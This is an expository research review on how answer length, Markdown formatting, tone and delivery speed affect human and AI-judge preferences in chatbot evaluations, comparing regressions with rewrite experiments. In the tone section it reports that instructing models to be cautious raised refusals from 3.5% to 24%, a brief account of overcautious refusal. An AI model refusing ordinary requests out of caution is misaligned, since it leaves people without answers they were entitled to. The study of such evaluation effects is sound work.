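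Their appendix includes eight randomly chosen answers to questions from ELI5, a collection of explanations for lay readers, with a reward for every version. Most of the rewards lie between 0.08 and 0.17. With single rewrites, the longer version scores higher in all eight, by an average of 0.019. With double rewrites, it scores higher in five, and the average difference falls to 0.002. Eight cases are too few for a reliable estimate, but they show that the measured effect of length can depend heavily on which two texts a researcher compares. Several of the originals are casually typed, and the rewrites are much tidier.

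Reber and colleagues tested RATE on reward models and a sentiment classifier, not on people. The algebra still works if log-odds of human choice replace the rewards, but the assumptions might not hold. For example, a typo may bother readers more in a two-line answer than in a long one, which would violate the additivity assumption.

People can also help to measure off-target changes directly. Reber and colleagues compared the rewards of original texts with those of twice-rewritten versions, which have the same value of the attribute as the originals. The rewards should match if rewriting changed nothing else, but they did not. In a human experiment, raters could choose between an original and its twice-rewritten version. If they chose the twice-rewritten version 60% of the time, the off-target changes would be worth about 0.4 logits.

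### Formatting is easier to change than length

Whether people's reactions to off-target changes would cancel depends heavily on the attribute. Markdown is the easiest case because a program can strip bold text and headers without changing any words, so there is nothing to cancel and a single comparison is enough. Adding formatting is harder because someone has to choose which words to emphasize. Tables are also difficult to strip because their contents may become hard to follow without rows and columns.

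A language model, by contrast, is better at adding some attributes than removing them. In *RewardExplainer* (2026), another model rated direct rewrites at 9.38 out of 10 when they added an attribute but only 7.97 when they removed one. The paper's own rewriting method narrowed the gap, with ratings of 9.60 and 9.32. A program is therefore the better choice for removing formatting whenever it can do the job.

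Length is the hardest case because the rewriter has to add filler or new claims to lengthen an answer, and shortening one often removes facts. In the lengthening example from Bharadwaj and colleagues, the original sentence says that regular exercise improves cardiovascular health, strengthens muscles and reduces stress. The longer version adds advice to jog or cycle for at least 30 minutes a day.

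Suppose people mildly dislike padding, so the content-fixed effect of length is −0.2 logits. Each rewrite also tidies the prose, which is worth 0.3 logits. Lengthening adds claims worth 0.4, and shortening removes facts worth 0.5. Suppose also that a second rewrite removes any claims the first one added but can't restore facts the first one removed. The estimates are then as follows.

| Estimate of the effect of length | Starting from short answers | Starting from long answers |
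|---|---|---|
| Single rewrite | −0.2 + 0.3 + 0.4 = +0.5 | −0.2 − 0.3 + 0.5 = 0 |
| Double rewrite | −0.2 + 0.4 = +0.2 | −0.2 + 0.4 = +0.2 |

The double rewrite removes the value of tidier prose from the estimate. It also removes the value of the deleted facts, because both versions lack them. But the added claims appear only in the longer version, so their value remains in the estimate and reverses its sign. Both starting points give the same wrong estimate, so comparing them would not reveal the error.

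The error is smaller if some of the added claims remain when the rewriter shortens the answer again. This happens in at least one ELI5 example. The original answer lists "Smaller form factors available" as an advantage of solid-state drives. The lengthened and then shortened version explains that the drives are smaller than hard disks and suit compact devices.

Cancellation can also fail because a text rewritten twice has had more chances to drift. When Belem and colleagues had models paraphrase their own output five times, most of the change in certainty in scientific sentences came with the first paraphrase, but in radiology reports the change kept growing. Claude Haiku 4.5 made 20% of the medical sentences more certain after one paraphrase and 40% after five. If each pass adds the same amount of drift, the double rewrite is off by that amount in one direction for long originals and in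 the other for short ones. These errors would then cancel in the average if the experiment used equal numbers of both.

### Changing length and content separately

Another approach, which Kim, Oh and Lee (2025) used to train reward models in *Mitigating Length Bias in RLHF through a Causal Lens*, is to make some pairs that differ only in length and others that differ only in content. For content-fixed pairs, GPT-4o-mini added or deleted filler and redundant sentences, paraphrased, or changed the format. For length-fixed pairs, it removed details, replaced information or otherwise altered the substance, while keeping the answer in the same length band, out of five.

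They produced about 474,000 content-fixed and 471,000 length-fixed pairs from 50,000 existing comparisons. A classifier trained to check the content accepted about 99% of them. GPT-4o-mini may have followed its instructions almost perfectly, but the classifier may also have missed some errors, as Kaliutau's results for other automatic checks suggest.

Kim and colleagues then used the content-fixed versions to test a reward model, without having people judge the pairs. They classified a comparison as length-biased if the model changed its choice for more than half of the altered versions, and 47% of the comparisons met this threshold. They had selected comparisons in which the preferred answer was longer, so the figure does not describe reward models' choices in general. Some reversals may also have come from the paraphrasing or the change of format.

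The same design would work with human raters. For the three honey answers, some raters would compare the terse answer with the padded one, and others would compare the padded answer with the fuller one. In the earlier invented example, these comparisons gave effects of −0.2 and +0.8 logits, which add up to the total effect of +0.6. Researchers could check this sum by also having raters compare the terse answer with the fuller one. If the result were far from +0.6, the value of extra length would depend on which answers people were comparing, and a single length coefficient would be misleading.

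### Randomizing an instruction instead

Researchers can also avoid rewriting. For each prompt, they flip a coin to decide whether to tell the model to be brief. The model writes its answer from scratch, and people compare it with another model's answer as usual.

Reber and colleagues prefer rewrites to pairs made by adding guidance to the prompt, because the two answers in such a pair may differ by chance in many respects. But chance differences even out over many prompts, leaving only the differences the instruction causes, including those in content. The experiment therefore gives an unbiased estimate of the instruction's total effect.

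That effect can include much more than length. In *A Concise Agent is Less Expert*, Cho, Yuan and colleagues (2026) had three language models reply to the opening messages of 200 conversations, with and without a request for a particular style. Another language model then compared each styled reply with a neutral one.

| Instruction | Judged more helpful than the neutral reply | Judged more expert |
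|---|---|---|
| Be concise | 23.2% | 25.6% |
| Be efficient | 33.8% | 37.8% |

Both instructions made replies much shorter, but the request for conciseness reduced the other qualities more. The wording of an instruction is part of the treatment, as it is with instructions to a rewriter. The judge was an AI model that may have treated length as a sign of expertise, so the figures do not measure how people would react.

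Adding a second instruction did not solve the problem. When Cho and colleagues told Llama 3 to be both concise and expert, its replies beat the neutral ones on expertise 71% of the time, up from 28% with the conciseness instruction alone. But their win rate on conciseness fell from 81% to 48%.

These side effects also make the instruction, like Arena's random draw of models, an invalid instrument for length. Setting a word target has the same drawback. *JudgmentBench* (2026) regenerated answers to a longer target and acknowledges that this may change their quality as well as their length.

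Arena could run this experiment with its existing software by entering the same model twice, once with the instruction and once without. Random draws would make the two entries comparable, and the difference between their ordinary Bradley–Terry coefficients would be the instruction's total effect in logits. If the adjustment in the style-controlled ranking matched that effect, the two entries would have the same score after style control. If the brief version scored higher, style control would be overcorrecting for the change in style that the instruction produced.

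## What people chose when the style was changed on purpose

Experiments in which researchers change an answer's length or formatting and then ask people to choose between answers are much rarer than regressions on votes. Most of these experiments are small, and in many the information in the answer changes too.

### More words against more information

One recent experiment separates length from information, using photo captions instead of chatbot answers. In *When More Words Say Less*, Kapur, Hawkins and Kreiss (2026) took 5,000 photographs with five human captions each and had GPT-4o-mini write two longer captions per photograph. The verbose caption had to repeat one of the originals in more words without adding information, while the composite caption combined the details of all five. For example, one original mentions three girls playing a video game together. The verbose caption describes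 them as "engaged in the activity of playing a video game", while the composite one adds that they are young, sitting next to each other and using a Nintendo Wii.

Thirty paid participants then made 30 choices each. Each time, they saw a photograph with two captions and picked the one they would rather receive if they couldn't see the picture. Verbose and composite captions that were paired together had similar lengths and differed mainly in information.

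Participants preferred the composite captions. Kapur and colleagues report a coefficient of 1.40 from a regression with one row per caption, which corresponds to a win rate of about 67% at equal length. The 95% interval runs from roughly 57% to 75%, after accounting for how choosing one caption always means rejecting the other. Composite captions also beat the originals, with an estimated win rate of 72% at equal length. The standard error for this estimate was more than twice as large, probably because composite captions tend to be longer than originals, which leaves few pairs of similar length.

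People therefore value extra information even when it adds no length. Comparing the verbose captions with the originals tests whether they also value extra length without extra information. Kapur and colleagues plot that comparison but report no coefficient for it.

The instructions warned participants that a long description can contain less information than a short one, and asked them to take this into account. Kapur and colleagues included the warning because raters often use length as a shortcut for judging other qualities. The warning makes the experiment a good test of whether people care about information, but a poor way to measure how much length sways people who haven't been warned.

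The verbose captions also added some information. In one, GPT-4o-mini explained that a hot dog is a cooked sausage in a sliced bun, though this is hardly useful. The same caption calls a man in glasses "a gentleman who is donning a pair of glasses", and such stilted wording may have lost the verbose captions some votes. Adding word frequency and readability to the regression did not change the results, but neither measures how odd a sentence sounds.

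### Padding an answer

Xu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Inside the Unfair Judge*, come closer to testing padding in chatbot answers. They studied AI judges and used human raters to check that their rewrites had not changed the quality of the answers. Six language models wrote the original answers to questions from nine benchmarks covering mathematics, medicine, common sense and other subjects. Another model lengthened answers by adding a few explanatory or transitional phrases. For example, one answer grew from 28 words to 44, partly by opening with "Looking carefully at the passage, we can see that".

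Six graduate students in computer science rated the rewrites on a five-point scale, where 3 meant a rewrite was as good as the original. Three students rated each of 250 pairs. The average for overall quality was 2.94, with a 95% interval of 2.87 to 3.01. If the averages for individual pairs follow a bell curve, the students preferred the rewrite in about 46% of pairs, with an interval of 41% to 51%. Padding seems to have made little difference and may have slightly lowered the ratings.

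However, Xu and colleagues also made shortened versions, and they don't specify whether the 250 pairs in the rating task contained longer rewrites, shorter ones or both. If the pairs contained both, a preference for length would cancel out in the average. Scores from one of their AI judges, Llama 3.1 8B, suggest how large an effect the average could hide. It gave the original answers 5.84 out of 10, the lengthened ones 6.00 and the shortened ones 5.24.

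The students' task also differed from voting. They rated each rewrite for factual consistency, logic and completeness as well as overall quality, so they were looking for lost or distorted facts. A person who just wants an answer might like or dislike padding more strongly than the students did. Three students rated versions with added citation markers in the same way, and the markers made equally little difference, with an average rating of 2.96.

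### Half as many words

An older and larger experiment changed length and content together. In *Style Over Substance*, Wu and Aji (2023) had GPT-4 answer 40 general questions, such as how to deal with stress, in about 100 words and again in about 50. Some answers were correct. Others contained one minor factual error, about three minor ones, about three major ones, or the spelling or grammar mistakes of someone learning English. Wu and Aji read all the answers and edited those that didn't fit their intended type. This gave them twelve kinds of answer, six at each length.

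They compared every kind of answer with every other kind on every question, in both orders, for a total of 5,280 comparisons. A group of 377 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk judged them all. Twenty experts, each with at least a master's degree from an English-speaking country, judged a sample of 200. Both groups could call a tie.

Averaged over the six kinds, the 100-word answers had Elo ratings 93 points above the 50-word answers among crowd workers, corresponding to a 63% win rate, and 154 points above them among experts, corresponding to 71%. Wu and Aji published no intervals. If all judgments were independent, the 95% intervals would be about 61% to 65% for the crowd and 62% to 79% for the experts. The real uncertainty is larger because every comparison uses answers to the same 40 questions.

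These figures are total effects, because GPT-4 wrote the two versions separately and a 100-word answer can hold more advice than a 50-word one. Wu and Aji also note that their judging criteria included level of detail, so they expected some preference for longer answers.

The planted errors provide a scale for the effect of length. The win rates below follow from the Elo ratings.

| Comparison | Crowd workers | Experts |
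|---|---|---|
| Correct 100-word answer against correct 50-word answer | 67% | 68% |
| Correct 100-word answer against 100-word answer with major errors | 59% | 83% |
| 100-word answer with major errors against correct 50-word answer | 58% | 31% |

Crowd workers penalized a correct answer more for being cut to half its length than for having about three major errors added. The errors were obvious, and one answer recommended ten cups of coffee a day and "Floga", a combination of flute-playing and yoga. Experts also cared about length, but they penalized errors far more.

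Crowd workers may not have noticed many of the errors. Their agreement with the experts was barely better than chance, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.08. Wu and Aji then asked for separate judgments of accuracy, helpfulness and language, but this did not significantly improve the crowd's evaluations. A rater who doesn't check facts sees only that one answer offers more advice, even if some of it is absurd.

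Two experiments suggest that longer answers may also do well because people trust them more, whether or not they are correct. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024), participants read an explanation of one of three lengths, then judged how likely an AI model's answer was to be right. Longer explanations raised their confidence but did not help them tell right answers from wrong ones. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), adding an explanation made people rely more on both correct and incorrect answers. When participants saw a wrong answer with an explanation, only 17.2% of their own answers were right, a lower share than when they saw a wrong answer without one. Participants also rated answers with explanations more highly.

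People can therefore prefer an answer with extra content even when that content isn't useful. The total effect of length measures how people respond to a longer answer, including any misplaced confidence it gives them, so it is not the value of the added information.

### Changing the tone

In experiments on tone, as in those on length, an instruction to change one feature usually changes others. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, added a hidden instruction to each prompt that told the model to be cautious or authoritative, or to use simple or complex language. Five models, including Llama 2 13B Chat and two from the company Cohere, summarized news articles, described products and answered how-to questions. The study covered 1,500 answers and 7,200 annotations. One group of raters scored each answer's quality from 1 to 5, a second marked errors,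 and a third rated how assertive and complex the answer was.

Cautious answers received the lowest quality scores, while authoritative and complex ones scored slightly above answers written without a style instruction. Across all answers, quality scores correlated with rated assertiveness at 0.68 and with rated complexity at 0.53. Hosking and colleagues note that causation could run in either direction, since raters may see a good answer as more assertive.

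The instruction to be cautious raised the share of refusals from 3.5% to 24%. Hosking and colleagues left refusals out of their main results, which removed more prompts from the cautious group than from the other groups, so the remaining answers did not respond to quite the same mix of prompts. Cautious answers also tended to be shorter, so part of their low score may be an effect of length.

Shorter answers had fewer claims to get wrong. When Hosking and colleagues checked a sample themselves, they found fewer factual errors in the cautious answers than in ordinary ones, but crowd workers thought the cautious answers had more. The workers' opinion of the tone had evidently affected their judgment of the facts.

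In another test, Hosking and colleagues showed raters some answers written for a different prompt. Raters correctly marked these as irrelevant, but also reported more factual errors in them, even though they had been told to judge facts regardless of the prompt. The researchers suspect that people form an overall impression first and then find errors to match it.

Tone seems to matter less when people see only one version of a chatbot than when they compare answers side by side. In *Mind the Style* (2026), participants used either a friendly or a direct version of a chatbot and then rated it. The friendly version averaged 6.16 for helpfulness and 3.79 for preference, while the direct one averaged 5.98 and 3.94. Neither difference was statistically significant.

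### With and without Markdown

The most striking figures for formatting come from *Generative UI* (Leviathan, Valevski and colleagues, 2026), which tested a Google system that responds to a prompt by building a web page. For comparison, the study included a language model's ordinary answers in Markdown and its answers without Markdown. The researchers used about 90 prompts from Arena and 100 of their own, most of them requests for information, and two raters judged each pair.

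| Prompts | Preferred Markdown | No preference | Preferred plain text | Win rate for Markdown, counting ties as half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arena | 81.1% | 17.8% | 1.1% | 90% |
| Information-seeking | 84.0% | 2.5% | 13.5% | 85% |

If judgments on different prompts are independent, the 95% intervals for the win rates are about 86% to 94% and 78% to 92%. A 90% win rate equals a lead of 2.2 logits, more than four times the effect that doubling an answer's length had on Wu and Aji's crowd workers.

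This doesn't show that bold text and headers have this large an effect when the words stay the same. Leviathan and colleagues describe the plain version only as output without Markdown. They don't say whether a program stripped the formatting from the same answer or the model wrote a new one, which could differ in content. The comparison also removes all formatting at once, so it can't show what a few more bold phrases would add to an answer that already has headings.

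The setting may have exaggerated the effect too. The study compared ways of presenting an answer, including web pages with images and interactive features, so raters probably paid more attention to appearance than someone who needs an answer would. When Leviathan and colleagues combined the judgments on all the formats into Elo ratings, Markdown led plain text by 264 points on the Arena prompts and 244 on the others. Those leads imply win rates of 82% and 80%, somewhat lower than in the direct comparisons but still very high.

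### Experiments on live sites

*Worth the Wait?* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) studied an experiment on the French site Compar:IA that kept the wording fixed and recorded users' own votes, but varied how an answer arrived rather than its length or formatting. From March 2026, when a visitor opened with a prompt that the chosen model had answered before, the site randomly either had the model write a new answer, which appeared bit by bit, or displayed a stored answer from the same model almost instantly.

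A stored answer was 25.8 percentage points less likely to win a decisive vote than a new answer to the same prompt, with a 95% interval of about 17 to 34 points. Because the stored answers might have been worse, Chen and colleagues also compared votes on the same 265 texts displayed in two ways. On average, a text won 57% of its decisive votes when it appeared gradually and 29% when it appeared at once, a difference of 1.2 logits.

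To explain their choices, voters called the same text less complete, more superficial and more often incorrect when it appeared at once. Its completeness and correctness had not changed, so these descriptions cannot reflect its true merits. This confirms the danger of using voters' own quality ratings as control variables, as the study of clinicians did.

The effect may vary by prompt, and the lottery over-represents common requests because it applied only to opening prompts that the site had received before. Visitors may also have distrusted an answer because it appeared instantly while the other was still appearing.

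Companies also run experiments on their chatbots' users, but these usually compare one whole version of a model with another. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026) reports tests of this kind, in which the developers monitored the average length of responses and the share that contained emoji but did not vary either separately. If users preferred a new version that wrote longer answers, such a test could not show whether length was the reason.

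As of early December 2026, Arena does not appear to have published the randomized trials of length and Markdown that Li and colleagues planned in 2024. In October 2026, Zilinskas and colleagues, who use votes from Compar:IA, wrote that a next step would be to vary presentation at random while holding content fixed, which would make their findings much stronger.

### Raters who did not ask the question

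Experiments give stronger evidence that formatting and delivery alone sway people than that length alone does. Longer texts won clearly only in experiments where they could also contain more information. The only numerical result for padded answers is close to zero, and it comes from six students who were asked to check quality. All of these experiments are compatible with length shifting preferences by a few percentage points in either direction when the content stays the same.

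Except on Compar:IA, the raters were also judging answers to other people's questions. Someone who asks how to deal with stress knows what they have already tried and whether they want a quick tip or a full plan, but a paid rater doesn't. The rater may treat detail as a sign of quality because an extra suggestion could help somebody, even if the person who asked has no use for it. The rater may also miss the importance of a detail that the person who asked would value. Raters could therefore overvalue or undervalue detail, and the direction of the error could differ between prompts.

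Reading time also affects raters and chatbot users differently. Wu and Aji made their crowd workers wait 20 seconds before submitting a choice, so that they would read both answers. The wait makes careless judgments less likely, but it also means that workers gained little by choosing without reading the longer text. A chatbot user can skim a long answer or give up on it, and the time it takes to read is part of what makes it better or worse than a short one.

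Finally, the texts were short. Kapur and colleagues used captions of a few sentences at most, and Wu and Aji's longest answers had about 100 words. Answers in Fradkin and colleagues' Arena sample averaged 800 tokens. Doubling a 50-word answer may add a second useful suggestion, but doubling a 400-word answer may add mostly repetition, so the preference for longer answers could weaken or reverse at the lengths chatbots now produce. To test this, researchers would need to shorten long answers without removing information and show them to the people who had asked the questions.

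## Studies that make both kinds of estimate

Regressions and experiments usually come from different researchers, who use different prompts, raters and models. When their results disagree, any of these differences could be the reason. Three studies narrow the possibilities by including both an analysis of ordinary choices and an experiment, although none of them keeps everything else the same between the two.

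### Lawyers and longer answers

*JudgmentBench* contains 30 realistic legal tasks, such as analysing a court order or drafting a closing checklist. For each task, the researchers had Claude Opus 4.6 write answers at three levels of quality: excellent, good and intermediate. The prompts for the three levels differed only in a profile that set the desired depth, precision, completeness, clarity of reasoning, judgment and nuance. Fifty-one practising lawyers then made 1,530 comparisons between answers of different levels, and they could not call a tie.

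The lawyers chose the answer built to be better 66.9% of the time. That answer was also the longer one in 99.3% of comparisons and the shorter one in only about 11. The votes therefore fit a preference for quality and a preference for length equally well. This is an extreme failure of overlap, and no regression on these votes could separate the effect of quality from that of length.

The researchers could still check whether a bigger gap in length went with a stronger preference.

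| Gap in words | Better answer won |
|---|---|
| 3–337 | 64.0% |
| 337–595 | 67.1% |
| 596–961 | 70.7% |
| 962–3,171 | 65.7% |

They found no significant trend (p = 0.206), but this is only weak evidence against an effect of length. Each percentage has a margin of error of about 5 points, which could hide a modest trend. The gap in words is also a crude measure, because an extra 600 words nearly doubles the length of a 700-word answer but adds only 15% to a 4,000-word one.

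For a more direct test, twelve of the lawyers returned to judge pairs they had judged before. The excellent answer was the same, but Claude had written a new version of the weaker one, with the same quality profile and a target length of

$$T = 2w_E - w_B$$

where w_E is the length of the excellent answer and w_B the original length of the weaker one. If these were 1,600 and 1,000 words, the target was 2,200. The gap stayed at 600 words, but the weaker answer was now the longer one.

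| Comparison | Judgments | Excellent answer won when longer | Excellent answer won when shorter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Excellent against intermediate | 180 | 74.4% | 42.8% |
| Excellent against good | 120 | 64.2% | 45.0% |
| All | 300 | 70.3% | 43.7% |

The overall drop was 26.7 percentage points, with a 95% interval of 11.3 to 41.1. So reversing the direction of the gap changed the lawyers' choices a great deal, even though the size of the gap did not predict them.

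### How much of the preference was due to length?

To divide the original advantage between length and everything else, the researchers use a simple model. Let L be the number of points an answer gains from being longer, and Q the number the excellent answer gains from its other merits. Reversing the lengths changes only the sign of L:

$$p_{\text{before}} = 50 + Q + L \qquad p_{\text{after}} = 50 + Q - L$$

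Subtracting one equation from the other gives L, and adding them gives Q:

$$L = \frac{70.3 - 43.7}{2} = 13.3 \qquad Q = \frac{70.3 + 43.7}{2} - 50 = 7.0$$

By this estimate, the longer of two equally good answers would win about 63% of the time, and the better of two equally long answers would win about 57%. Length would account for about 66% of the excellent answer's original advantage of 20.3 points. The intervals are wide, from 5.7 to 20.5 points for L and from 0.7 to 13.2 points for Q.

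The model assumes that rewriting the weaker answer changed its length but not its quality, which is hard to believe. The typical excellent answer was twice as long as the intermediate one, so the intermediate answer had to become about three times as long. Claude could reach that length only by adding analysis, which makes an answer better, or by padding, which probably makes it worse.

Suppose that the rewriting narrowed the gap in quality by d points. Then L is (26.7 − d)/2, and the estimates change as follows.

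| What the new version did to the quality gap | Due to length (L) | Due to quality (Q) |
|---|---|---|
| Widened it by 5 points | 15.8 | 4.5 |
| Left it unchanged | 13.3 | 7.0 |
| Narrowed it by 5 points | 10.8 | 9.5 |
| Closed it completely | 6.3 | 14.0 |
| Reversed it, by 26.7 points in all | 0 | 20.3 |

If the extra analysis made the weaker answer as good as the excellent one, length explains less than a third of the original advantage instead of two thirds. The researchers warn that their calculation does not separate length bias from substance, and they note that thorough legal work may need to be long.

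The estimate also assumes that lawyers respond to the difference in word count. The reversal preserved that difference but not the ratio. A typical excellent answer went from twice as long as the intermediate one to two thirds as long, so its disadvantage in ratio was smaller than its earlier advantage. If lawyers respond to the ratio, as Arena's style control assumes, length accounts for about four fifths of the excellent answer's lead over the intermediate one in the same votes, rather than two thirds.

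The study also describes no control group of lawyers who judged unchanged pairs a second time, so some of the drop could come from the second round itself. For instance, lawyers who had become less careful would choose more randomly, which would pull the win rate towards 50% but not below it. The win rate did fall below 50%, to 43.7%, but perhaps only by chance, since just twelve people voted. Another control group could have judged new versions of the weaker answers at their original length, to show whether regeneration alone made a difference.

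### Training labels and rewritten answers

Bharadwaj and colleagues compare the labels in a data set for training reward models with people's choices in a rewriting experiment. In a sample of 2,500 pairs from the training data, when only one answer was formatted as a list, it was chosen 65.5% of the time.

In the experiment, GPT-4o answered 100 one-sentence questions from Chatbot Arena. Following the double-rewrite method, it then rewrote each answer to be longer and rewrote that longer version to be shorter, and was told to change nothing else. People compared the two rewrites. A separate set of pairs varied how structured the answer was. Three people judged each pair by majority vote and could call it a tie. Bharadwaj and colleagues dropped pairs with a tie or a three-way split.

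| Attribute | Pairs left | Version with more of it won | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 89 | 33.7% | 25% to 44% |
| Structure | 95 | 89.5% | 82% to 94% |

In the experiment, people preferred the shorter version of an answer and strongly preferred the more structured one. The effect of structure was much larger than in the training labels, whereas we would expect it to be smaller if unmeasured quality had inflated the estimate from the labels. The correlation between length and people's choices was about the same in both.

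Majority voting exaggerates these percentages. If 60% of individuals prefer the shorter version of every answer, a majority of three will prefer it 65% of the time. The published agreement rates imply that the three raters were unanimous on only 14 of the 89 pairs for length and 40 of the 95 for structure. These counts imply that individual raters chose the longer version between 37% and 50% of the time and the more structured version between 70% and 83% of the time, counting ties as half. The raters' dislike of length could therefore be quite mild.

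Another problem with the structure result is that the prompt printed for removing structure is identical to the one for removing flattery. This is probably a copying error in the paper. But if GPT-4o did receive that prompt, the versions meant to be plain may have kept much of their structure, and it would be unclear what people were choosing between.

### Most of the training labels are not human

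Bharadwaj and colleagues describe the training labels in the Skywork data set as human preferences, but most of them come from AI models. *Skywork-Reward* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) lists who or what labelled each part of the data set.

| Source of labels | Pairs | Share |
|---|---|---|
| ArmoRM, a reward model | 59,539 | 73% |
| Human annotators | 13,930 | 17% |
| GPT-4 | 8,504 | 10% |

Nearly half of the human share, 6,709 pairs, comes from a collection about safety. Liu and colleagues turned its labels into preferences by ranking a refusal above an answer if the prompt is harmful and below it if the prompt is benign. Only the remaining 7,221 pairs, 9% of the total, reflect people's ratings of how helpful an answer was.

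These counts may differ slightly from those in the version that Bharadwaj and colleagues used. According to the blog post *Open-Data Reward Model Evaluations are Dead*, Skywork's developers released a second version because the first accidentally overlapped with a test set. The overlap came from one of the parts that ArmoRM had labelled. The new version still has about 80,000 pairs, according to its name, so ArmoRM must have supplied most of its labels too.

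The 65.5% figure therefore mainly measures what a reward model prefers. It can't show how far a regression on human votes would differ from an experiment with human raters. The similar correlations for length can't show this either, because they also compare people with a mostly artificial judge.

### Matching answers by meaning

In *How Individual Traits and Language Styles Shape Preferences In Open-ended User-LLM Interaction*, Chevi, Inui and colleagues (2025) started with human votes from two Arena collections and a third data set, MultiPref. They kept only pairs of answers with similar meanings, as measured by embedding similarity. The workshop version of the paper reports 1,069 to 1,472 pairs per collection. They then used logistic regression to relate people's choices to nine style features.

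The richness feature counts nouns, adjectives and conjunctions, so it generally increases with length. The presentation feature measures the use of Markdown, such as bold text and numbered lists.

In the experiment, GPT-4o-mini rewrote answers to three questions, including why people share memes with their friends. The answers varied in nine styles, each with three levels. A participant saw an answer at all three levels of one style, with the other eight styles held fixed, and picked a favourite. The next choice started from that version and varied another style.

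| Feature | Arena votes, two collections | MultiPref | Experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Richness | 63% and 65% | 55% | 51% |
| Presentation | 52% and 54% | 55% | 53% |

These win rates follow from the published changes in odds for a one-unit increase in a feature. Chevi and colleagues do not define the unit, but it is probably a standard deviation. It can't be a single word, because one extra noun would hardly raise a win rate to 63%.

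Richness seems to have a large effect in the Arena votes and almost none in the experiment, while the figures for presentation are similar in both. This could be because richer answers on Arena were also better in ways the regression didn't account for. But the experiment is too small to be strong evidence. Ten people made 600 choices, and only 162 remained after filtering. If the estimate for richness is about as precise as the one for vocabulary, its 95% interval runs from roughly 43% to 58%, which includes the MultiPref figure but neither Arena figure.

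The experiment also defines richness differently. Its middle level adds relevant context, but its highest level adds "excessive details, tangents, or background information" that do not help answer the question. If people like the context and dislike the tangents, a single coefficient for richness could be close to zero even though both reactions are strong.

Everyone saw all three versions, and the software randomized the order of the styles and of the levels. This allows a fair comparison if each rewrite changes only one style, but Chevi and colleagues do not report checking that. The starting text for each choice depended on the participant's earlier choices, so the estimates describe answers that people had already adjusted to their own taste.

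### The estimates side by side

The table adds the main results from earlier sections. A win rate above 50% means that people preferred the answer with more of the attribute.

| What the answer had more of | Kind of evidence | Source | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| About three times the length, equal judged accuracy | Regression | Fradkin and colleagues | 60% |
| Length and built-in quality together | Raw votes | *JudgmentBench* | 67% |
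| Length, assuming regeneration left quality unchanged | Experiment | *JudgmentBench* | 63% |
| Richness, similar meaning | Regression | Chevi and colleagues | 55–65% |
| Richness, same original answer | Experiment | Chevi and colleagues | 51% |
| Twice the length, written separately | Experiment | Wu and Aji | 63% (crowd), 71% (experts) |
| Information, at equal length | Experiment | Kapur and colleagues | 67% |
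| A few added phrases, possibly mixed with cuts | Experiment | Xu and colleagues | 46% |
| Length, told to change nothing else | Experiment | Bharadwaj and colleagues | 34% (majority of three) |
| 27 more bold spans | Regression | Fradkin and colleagues | 51% |
| A list where the other answer has none | Mostly AI labels | Bharadwaj and colleagues | 65.5% |
| Markdown, similar meaning | Regression | Chevi and colleagues | 52–55% |
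| Markdown, same original answer | Experiment | Chevi and colleagues | 53% |
| Structure, told to change nothing else | Experiment | Bharadwaj and colleagues | 89.5% (majority of three) |
| Any Markdown against none | Experiment | Leviathan and colleagues | 85–90% |

The experiments on length differ more from each other than from the regressions. One experiment gives 34% and others give 63% to 71%, while the regression estimate is 60%. For formatting, two of the three experiments give far larger effects than any regression. Differences in answer quality that the regressions didn't measure can't explain this pattern on their own.

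### Unmeasured quality

The lawyers' judgments provide the clearest evidence that quality inflates the apparent effect of length. In the 300 matched judgments, the longer answer originally won about 70% of the time. Based on length alone, it would win 63% of the time if the new versions were no better than the old ones, or 56% if they closed the quality gap. Attributing the whole advantage to length would therefore overstate its effect by 7 to 14 points. However, researchers created this link between length and quality with a prompt, and the link may be weaker among Arena's answers.

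Matching answers by meaning, as Chevi and colleagues did, removes less of this bias than it seems to. Two answers can have similar embeddings just because they discuss the same subject, even if one is more complete or contains an error. The terse and fuller honey answers would probably count as similar. That may be why richness still had such a large coefficient among the matched Arena pairs.

Reber and colleagues' tests on reward models also support this, since the estimated effect of length fell sharply when they replaced the naive comparison with double rewrites. But the naive comparison understates the effect of length if longer answers contain more errors. *Do Chatbot LLMs Talk Too Much?* (2026) cites earlier research in which verbose answers were often less accurate and models tended to be wordier when uncertain.

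### Length with and without information

Whether the extra text contains anything new explains more of the disagreement about length. Wu and Aji's experiment and *JudgmentBench* allowed longer answers to include more content, and the longer answer won at least 63% of the time in both. When Bharadwaj and colleagues told the rewriter to change only the length, the longer answer won 34% of the time. All three are experiments, so the confounding that affects regressions cannot explain the difference between them.

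Tests on AI judges separate the two kinds of length more clearly. *Judging the Judges* (2026) used one set of pairs that matched an original answer with an expanded version that added little new content, and another that matched a complete answer with a version cut to about 40% of its length. Four judges picked the complete answer over the cut one in 88% to 100% of cases. Three of them also favoured the expanded answers, but Claude slightly preferred the originals, which suggests that a judge can reward completeness without rewarding length. Running the same test with human raters could show whether most people do the same.

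The result from Bharadwaj and colleagues also mixes the effect of padding with the effect of wording. Their example of a longer version is full of stiff phrases such as "muscular fortification through resistance training", and people may have rejected the wording instead of the length. In the Arena regression by Fradkin and colleagues, answers that are easier to read win slightly more often, so rewrites that become harder to read as they get longer would make length look worse than it is.

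### The size of the contrast

The table compares changes of very different sizes. The 60% from Arena is for answers about three times as long, and it falls to 56% for answers twice as long. The excellent legal answers were typically only 1.4 or 2 times as long as the weaker ones, yet length seems to have mattered more to the lawyers. Putting both estimates on the same scale makes them disagree more. The conversion is also uncertain, because the lawyers did not respond reliably to the size of the gap in length.

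For formatting, the size of the contrast can't fully explain the gap between the two kinds of estimate. Adding some bold text is a smaller change than restructuring an entire answer, but the Arena coefficients imply that removing all the bold text, headers and lists from an average answer would lower its win rate by only a few percentage points. The regression would come close to 89.5% only if the first heading or list mattered far more than later ones.

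A less obvious reason is that the two answers in a rewriting experiment have nearly the same content, so formatting is almost the only thing to choose by. In an ordinary vote, the answers also differ in substance, which often decides the outcome regardless of formatting. Suppose formatting is worth 1.2 logits. The formatted answer wins 77% of the time if the content is identical, but only about 64% of the time if differences in content add or subtract a random amount with a standard deviation of 3 logits. This drop is due to non-collapsibility, not confounding.

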